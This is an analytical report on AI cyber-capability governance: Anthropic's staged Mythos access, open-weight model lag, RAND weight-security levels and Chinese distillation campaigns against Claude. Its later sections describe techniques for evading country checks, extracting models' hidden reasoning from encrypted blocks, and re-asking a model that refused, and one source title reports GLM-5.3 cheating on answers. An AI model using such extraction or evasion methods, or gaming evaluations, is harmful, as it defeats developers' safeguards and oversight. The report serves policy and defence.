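Monitoring is meant to catch what the filters let through. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do, and people review the activity that automated systems flag. Anthropic depends on its cloud partners for this, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of flagged activity, so Anthropic admits only some Bedrock customers to the programme.

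Rate limits cap how much one account can do in a given time. They would slow someone trying to scan thousands of programs for weaknesses, but not someone with a single target. Subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models, but the company presents this limit as a subscription term, not a safeguard.

Finally, Anthropic chose the order in which people got the model. It began with about 50 organisations and quadrupled that number in June. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with the filters on and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to existing members. Independent researchers could apply for Mythos models in October. At each stage the company could watch for abuse and, if necessary, return to the previous stage.

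OpenAI also reserved some access for vetted users. It offered GPT-5.5 publicly with limits on dangerous cybersecurity work, and gave vetted researchers and organisations a version with fewer guardrails, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes. Anthropic at first withheld its whole model, whereas OpenAI withheld only the version with fewer guardrails. OpenAI's approach gives everyone the ordinary benefits at once, but the filters have to work from the first day. By November OpenAI had also added a more exclusive level, offering GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, only to selected customers of a programme called Daybreak Red.

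These filters now have to block substantial hacking capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test AISI published on 1 December that uses a simulated company network hardened with the help of a security firm. Each model started on one machine with no login details for the company's systems and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

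AISI had switched the safeguards off, so the test measures how dangerous the models are without them, not how well the safeguards work. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because no human defenders responded and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The company Irregular tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, with its safeguards in place. It gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. It refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

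Once a developer has published a model's weights, trained refusals are almost the only one of these safeguards left, and they can be easy to get around. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined a task, and the testers then asked again.

### How long the head start lasts

These restrictions apply to only one company's models, so their value to defenders depends on how soon someone else offers the same ability without them. The most likely source is an open-weight model. Estimates of how long that will take range from about two to seven months.

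In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag in general ability by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, Barry estimated that the lag for cybersecurity alone was six to seven months.

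| Estimate | Ability measured | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

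Part of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. In May, Epoch AI had put the general lag at four months, well below its later figure for cybersecurity. One reason may be that open-weight models are closer to the frontier on short, self-contained tasks than on long attacks, in which a model has to carry out a plan over dozens of steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found this pattern in its July tests, though AISI considers its result on long attacks weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

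Barry's estimate predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November. Raschka's figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and 93 days 29 days later. His method also ignores models that the public cannot use, such as Mythos Preview, so members of a restricted programme may have a longer lead than he calculates.

The cybersecurity figure is more relevant to a decision to withhold a hacking model, but even that is an average over many skills. Mythos Preview's most alarming skill, producing complete exploits, spread faster. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after the Glasswing announcement. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos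 Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open weights look dangerous, but the result also means that its own lead on this test had nearly disappeared.

Rival developers of closed models can also shorten the interval. AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 publicly. If OpenAI had released it without working safeguards, Anthropic's restraint would have gained very little time.

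A head start of four to seven months is quite possibly enough for a company that owns its code and employs people to fix it, but it is tight for open-source projects. By convention, the finder of a flaw gives the maintainers up to 90 days before publishing the details. If a patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after it so that users can update. A flaw patched near the deadline could therefore stay private for about four and a half months, which is most of the head start, not counting the months a finding may wait for someone to check it.

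The patch can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the code but before users received the update. Early access helps defenders only when users install the patches, and Mosk's data do not show whether they did.

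Hardware requirements slow some attackers down. The largest open-weight models need far more computing equipment than most people who download them own, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But renting access is cheap. Mediafax, citing WIRED, describes a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

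Defenders also need a new head start with each generation of models. In April no model could reliably break into a hardened network, and by December two could do it in AISI's test. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, one could do the same by the middle of 2027. That is a rough extrapolation, and AISI warns that past lags do not show whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. But defenders would be unwise to plan on having more time.

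### Who was left out

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Both AI companies also gain commercially, since they can sell a model they describe as too dangerous for general sale. The choice of launch partners also affected those partners' competitors. JPMorganChase was the only bank named, although every large bank is a target.

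Once Anthropic had decided neither to release the model to everyone nor to withhold it entirely, somebody had to choose who could use it. Starting with the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services is easy to defend, because fixes to their software also protect people who have never heard of Glasswing. Leaving such choices to one company for long is harder to justify. Anthropic seemed to accept this in April, when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such projects.

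Foreign governments and companies have a different complaint. The launch partners were all American, and the June expansion only partly changed that. The US government now helps to review every new application for the highest tier, so a European power company that wants to test its grid with the least restricted model depends on Washington as well as on Anthropic. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It also says Anthropic is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad.

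Rules that Anthropic had adopted before Mythos existed barred Chinese and Russian firms from joining. Mosk likens the effect to an export control imposed by a private company. Admitting these firms could let a government hostile to the United States use the model to attack the software it was meant to protect. But Huawei and Lenovo sell their products around the world, so their foreign customers are also exposed when those products stay less secure.

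Excluded firms did get an unplanned benefit when outside researchers began reporting more flaws in their products. Many software companies pay bounties for such reports. After the launch, these researchers, who had no access to Mythos, had to compete with the members' own security teams. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

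At first, small organisations had the least chance of being chosen. Anthropic has since opened the Defense tier to individuals on paid plans, and in August it created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits pay for computing time, but many maintainers lacked people to check and repair what the model had already found.

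Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says these organisations can also defend themselves with open-weight models, as his own company did during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts his view with that of Papadatos, the director of the safety group SaferAI, who thinks it is overstated. Papadatos argues that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. If he is right, wider access to the tools will not be enough for the slowest defenders, who most need time. Anthropic can give them some by restricting its own models, but it has no power over what Zhipu or DeepSeek publishes.

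## Model weights: how far a company can defend them against states

Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview work only while no outsider has a copy of the model's weights. Identity checks, filters, rate limits and monitoring run on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Someone running a stolen copy elsewhere would face none of these controls and could use it as freely as an open-weight model.

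Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, of the best models of their day as having leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

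Model weights are easier to defend because they fill terabytes, which take time to copy, and because most employees can do their work without reading the raw file.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

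| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, restricted software for using the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
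| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that shield the weights while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

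The two highest levels differ partly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. According to RAND, the leading institutions can each run standard operations more than 100 times a year, but even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful of operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise well ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

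Stopping most attacks may not be enough, because a thief needs only one success to steal the weights. If a company defeats 95% of serious attempts and faces ten in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about how much effort is enough.

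In July 2026 RAND extended the framework to know-how, such as training techniques, without revising the levels for weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on some techniques in a brief conversation. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent that, so even a company with perfectly secure weights could lose part of its lead.

### How far companies have got

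A developer can take many of the most useful steps without anyone's permission. RAND (2024) recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, hire outsiders to test the defences and set up programmes against insider threats. These measures were not yet in wide use, but RAND thought that developers could adopt all of them within a year.

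Anthropic has since adopted several such measures. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) describes ten controls. A second employee must approve access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and privileged cloud users must log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. For illustration, two terabytes would take about half an hour to copy at one gigabyte per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second.

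These controls are part of Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which the company says it could introduce alone and at reasonable cost. They are aimed at criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer could qualify.

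RAND's SL3, which is easily confused with ASL-3, includes defense against insiders of this kind. By Anthropic's own description, ASL-3 therefore falls somewhat short of SL3.

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. That rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026).

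Anthropic conceded in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet prevent weight theft by sophisticated insiders or states using new methods. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's three reasons for expecting the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to copy through the API. A company that restricts access to a dangerous model therefore needs better security than one that sells access without restrictions.

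Suppliers are already a weak point. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms gained access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

Anthropic aims higher for the industry as a whole. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 once models can automate research, and says this should keep even users backed by top-tier states from causing a catastrophe with stolen weights. That is hard to reconcile with RAND's definitions, in which SL4 stops standard state operations and only SL5 is meant to stop the highest-priority ones. A model that could replace a laboratory's researchers would surely be a high-priority target. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching automated AI research as a primary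 case for SL5.

Anthropic has also studied more extreme security measures in what it calls "moonshot" projects. In one, it built prototypes of isolated working environments and ran ordinary tasks in them to measure the loss of productivity. It has begun to introduce some of the controls it identified and plans to run models in isolated environments soon. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matter more as it builds its own.

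The other project deals with tampering. An attacker who secretly changed the weights might do as much damage as one who copied them, for example by making the model serve the attacker's goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began to digitally sign all its internal model traffic, which revealed one harmless error.

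### What a government could add

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because the necessary technology was not available. It did not think a company could use products then on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Even with better products, it expected developers to need help from the national security community.

Threat intelligence is the simplest kind of help a government can give. Several of RAND's experts said the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that studies only published incidents will therefore underestimate its opponents. A government can tell the company which methods a foreign intelligence service is using and which suppliers that service has already broken into, so the security team knows where to look first.

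Government vetting of staff is harder for a company to replicate by spending money. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of checks, from basic screening to interviews with an employee's references, and closer monitoring for people with more access. They call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough. An employer cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign service. If it discovers a spy, it can do little more than dismiss her and call the police. Counter-intelligence work, such as tracing her handlers and finding their other recruits, is a job for the state.

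Secure hardware takes years to design, and AI developers don't usually control the design. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial security designs generally exclude physical attacks. A developer can ask its supplier for changes. A government could also pay for the research or refuse to buy chips that lack these protections.

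A company can do more about its buildings. The draft standard borrows from the rules for rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence, including the requirements for shielding against stray electronic signals. It lets the company's security chief approve the site instead of a government inspector. The company could therefore build the facility itself, although it would benefit from an inspector who knows how foreign services have entered such places.

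Some cooperation has begun. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project in which government specialists work with security staff from AI companies and data centres. Anthropic also supplies special versions of Claude on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where every user must have a security clearance. This shows that a frontier developer can work inside a classified system, but it does little to protect the company's main models, because a thief can target whichever copy is least protected.

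The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for securing AI infrastructure, and several proposals would go further. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that two US government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write voluntary security standards for frontier developers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's original study, calls for a national effort to reach the top security level. Anthropic describes protecting the most powerful models as a national security matter that needs cooperation between government and industry.

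### The cost in speed

Good security slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that the necessary steps include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. As a partial solution, RAND suggested letting many researchers use the weights through software that makes copying difficult.

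SL5 would disrupt the work much more. The draft standard requires each store of weights to stay in one building, and any large transfer to another building to be made on an encrypted physical device. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

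If such measures made every project take 25% longer, a year's research would take 15 months, and the three-month delay might erase the company's lead over its closest American rival. A theft could also erase that lead, so the company has a commercial reason to invest in security. But it has no commercial reason to spend more to prevent the harm that a stolen model might do to everyone else.

Security also protects the public less when only one company has it. If three developers have similar models, a foreign intelligence service will probably target the least protected one. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal minimum would at least stop American companies from gaining an advantage by neglecting security, but it would not bind foreign rivals, who could catch up while American companies work on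 security.

Anthropic delayed its next training run while it moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for using its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. But Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before that target. A company can't build the facilities, hardware and vetting system in the few months between two models, so it has to begin years before it is sure it needs them.

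### Whether help brings control

Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that AI laboratories should stop operating like ordinary technology companies and become strategic national assets. Such assets rarely stay free of government direction. The state would have good reason to ask who can see the models it is protecting and where the company may run them.

The most extreme option is a project that the government runs itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines this option without endorsing it, and lists the difficulty of preventing theft as one reason that safety and security might be beyond the private sector's abilities. She notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US president direct the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Read literally, the act might allow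 the government to take so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the government could do this in practice, especially without Congress or the courts, is disputed.

Putting all the work in one secure project would leave fewer places to steal from, and a government could slow the project down without worrying about a domestic competitor. It would also concentrate an enormous amount of power, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protected channels for dissent, rules for stopping the project in an emergency, and a board with legal authority to block major decisions. She warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies.

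Smaller kinds of government help carry smaller risks. A warning about a planned attack gives officials little power over a company, even if a few employees need clearances to read it. Vetting employees gives officials much more power, because a government can refuse to clear them, and a laboratory with many foreign researchers might lose some of its best people. The US government has already asked for early access to powerful models for another purpose. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes a voluntary review, prompted by the models' hacking abilities, that would begin up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners.

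A government may want the weights for itself. RAND warns that weights are much harder for a company to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. A developer that lets officials design its security should therefore keep some control over access, for example by requiring its own staff to approve every access to the weights. That would guard against secret copying, but not against a court order or a new law.

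## Access from China: sales bans and copying through the API

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, a rival with enough accounts can collect millions of the model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. American developers refuse to serve China partly for this reason. In 2026 they published figures on how much Chinese laboratories had obtained anyway.

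### How a developer refuses a country

A developer decides where to sell and publishes a list of supported countries. Anthropic's list leaves out China, Russia and Iran, among others. To enforce such a list, a developer has to work out where each customer is and who controls that customer. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes ways around most of the usual checks.

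| Check | What it tells the developer | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where a request seems to come from | A residential proxy, which relays the request through a home connection in a permitted country |
| Payment card | Who is paying, and from which country | Stolen cards, or virtual cards |
| API key | Which existing customer is making the request | A key stolen from that customer |
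| Identity check | Whether a real, eligible person holds the account | A false identity |
| Ownership | Whether a company in an excluded country controls the customer | A shell company with no visible link to its parent |

Resellers open thousands of accounts under false details and sell access to people in China, where they are known as "transfer stations". The developer sees only the reseller's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from laboratories with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

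A Chinese company could get access more simply by registering a subsidiary abroad and signing up as a local business. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even if their managers would rather not. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), no major American AI company had publicly announced an ownership rule before, and this one could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

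The rule is hard to apply. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns all of a software firm in Japan. The software firm is ineligible, but its Japanese registration papers may not mention China at all. It would lose access at once if it declared its Chinese parent, but if it hid the parent, it would keep access until somebody noticed. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax went further and used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

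### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*).

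The September report named seven companies and gave much larger numbers for five of them. The daily rates below are simple averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
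| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two shouldn't be added. Part of the growth since February may come from better detection, but naming the laboratories in public did not stop them.

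Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved the exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. The requests included surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, and working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

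OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was still using such methods to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a much smaller campaign centred on people associated with Moonshot. It peaked at 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI counted only requests that followed one pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, so its figure is not comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI did not know whether all the operators belonged to one group, and it did not say how often they had succeeded.

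### How the companies traced the requests

A single request for a careful analysis of some data looks like ordinary work, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on such a request, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also looked for accounts that shared payment methods or sent synchronized traffic.

Anthropic linked the accounts to particular laboratories by comparing internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests. Other companies sometimes recognised the same actors on their own platforms. The technical data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and the timing of the activity linked to MiniMax fitted that company's published product plans.

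Outsiders have seen little of the data behind the accusations, and both accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Moonshot has repeatedly denied the allegations and credits its progress to a redesigned architecture, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. None of the three laboratories accused in February had answered publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

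Other sources give this some support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models do train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distillation, adding StepFun to those named above, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

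The evidence does not fully support that last claim. The agencies say, for instance, that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, the month after Fable 5's release, so the copied data can only have gone into the last weeks of training. It may still have helped a good deal in post-training.

### What a model can learn from another's answers

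Besides training its model on copied answers, a laboratory can have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, then reward those that score well. Anthropic saw both methods used.

In the January 2025 paper that introduced its R1 model, DeepSeek measured how much a smaller model could gain by copying R1. The smaller model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. It solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error alone, and 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. R1 solved 79.8%, so copying closed more than three quarters of the gap between the model trained by trial and error and R1.

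Those numbers make distillation hard to block. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, collecting 800,000 would take less than seven hours. If Anthropic had blocked 95% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, more than 7 million would still have got through. Not every exchange makes a good training example, and a frontier model today needs to learn much more than school mathematics. But Anthropic found that a model can improve significantly from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

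The student model is still limited by its size and earlier training, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. Copying also teaches it only what is in the teacher model's outputs, so a laboratory that relies on copying has to keep collecting new ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

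A model copied through the API mostly lacks the original's safeguards. The filters stay on the developer's computers, and a laboratory that wants useful training data has little reason to keep the refusals. Dangerous abilities may still transfer. Anthropic says that, in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges had little to do with either, though it gave no figures. The claim is plausible, because a model that reasons better in general will also reason better about weapons.

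Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting around refusals, against 8% for American models. This is weaker evidence about copying than it may seem. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety, which would produce the same result whether or not it had copied anything.

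### The contest over hidden reasoning

The most valuable output to copy is a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers, because a model trained on it can learn from each step as well as the final answer. Developers therefore hide the full reasoning and show users a summary at most.

Customers could still extract the hidden reasoning. To avoid storing it, the developer sends it to the customer as an encrypted block, which the customer's software returns with the next request. The model can read the block, but the customer can't. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved blocks from Claude, put them into new conversations and got the model to write out the contents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar technique and stresses that nobody broke the encryption.

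Independent researchers found the same flaw in early July. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no longer worked after the three companies had acknowledged the researchers' report.

The attackers also adapt. One laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Anthropic has since added "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning. Such editing is a common way to get a model to reveal its reasoning.

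Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. This was partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one of the unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A new American rule on rented computing power could delay the model further. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like much larger ones.

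The defences also pushed copiers towards other models. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Anthropic saw Zhipu do something similar before Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up when the filters spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because it judged their safeguards weaker. If a developer protects only its newest model, copiers may therefore target its older ones instead.

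### What takes more than one company

A developer can monitor its own traffic, ban accounts, require identity documents and show less of a model's reasoning without anyone's permission. It can also sue, but a judgment against a shell company may be worth nothing, a Chinese court may not enforce an American judgment, and copyright may not cover machine-written text. Other measures require other people to act.

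| Measure | What one developer can do | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Find networks of false accounts | Search its own traffic | Rival developers, cloud companies and resellers, who see the rest |
| Check who the customer is | Verify its direct customers | Cloud companies that also sell the model, or a government that makes them check |
| Limit what an answer gives away | Summarise reasoning, filter answers | Other developers with similar models |
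| Punish the copier | Close accounts, sue for breach of terms | Legislators, prosecutors and sanctions officials |

Sharing signals is the easiest of these. A reseller that Anthropic bans today can use the same payment cards and internet addresses at OpenAI tomorrow, unless Anthropic shares those details with OpenAI. One network can also serve several laboratories. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

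Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. So the companies can already cooperate to some extent, but Anthropic has asked policymakers to make sharing easier and to clarify in law that distillation attacks are illegal. Customers' details are sensitive, and competing companies have reason to be careful about exchanging them.

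So far, the US government has warned about distillation more than it has punished it. The White House science office issued a memo, and by May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill. The State Department told its posts abroad to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese AI, DW reported.

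The September advisory recommends that companies detect suspicious use, share what they find across the industry, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful as training data. A company that ignores these recommendations breaks no law.

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November does have legal force, but it covers computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that sellers of advanced chips must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If a data centre cannot provide enough information, the rule treats that as a warning sign, which the seller must resolve before going ahead. A similar duty on everyone who resells access to frontier models would target the transfer stations directly, but it would work only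 on resellers that an American court, or a cooperative foreign one, could reach.

### Whose interests the bans serve

Developers have a commercial reason to oppose distillation. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that, for 98% of customers, a 1 to 2% difference in knowledge isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. A copy that close to the original would threaten the original's price. Commercial interest explains the ownership rule less well, because the rule turned away paying customers, though it may also have kept some future competitors from using Claude.

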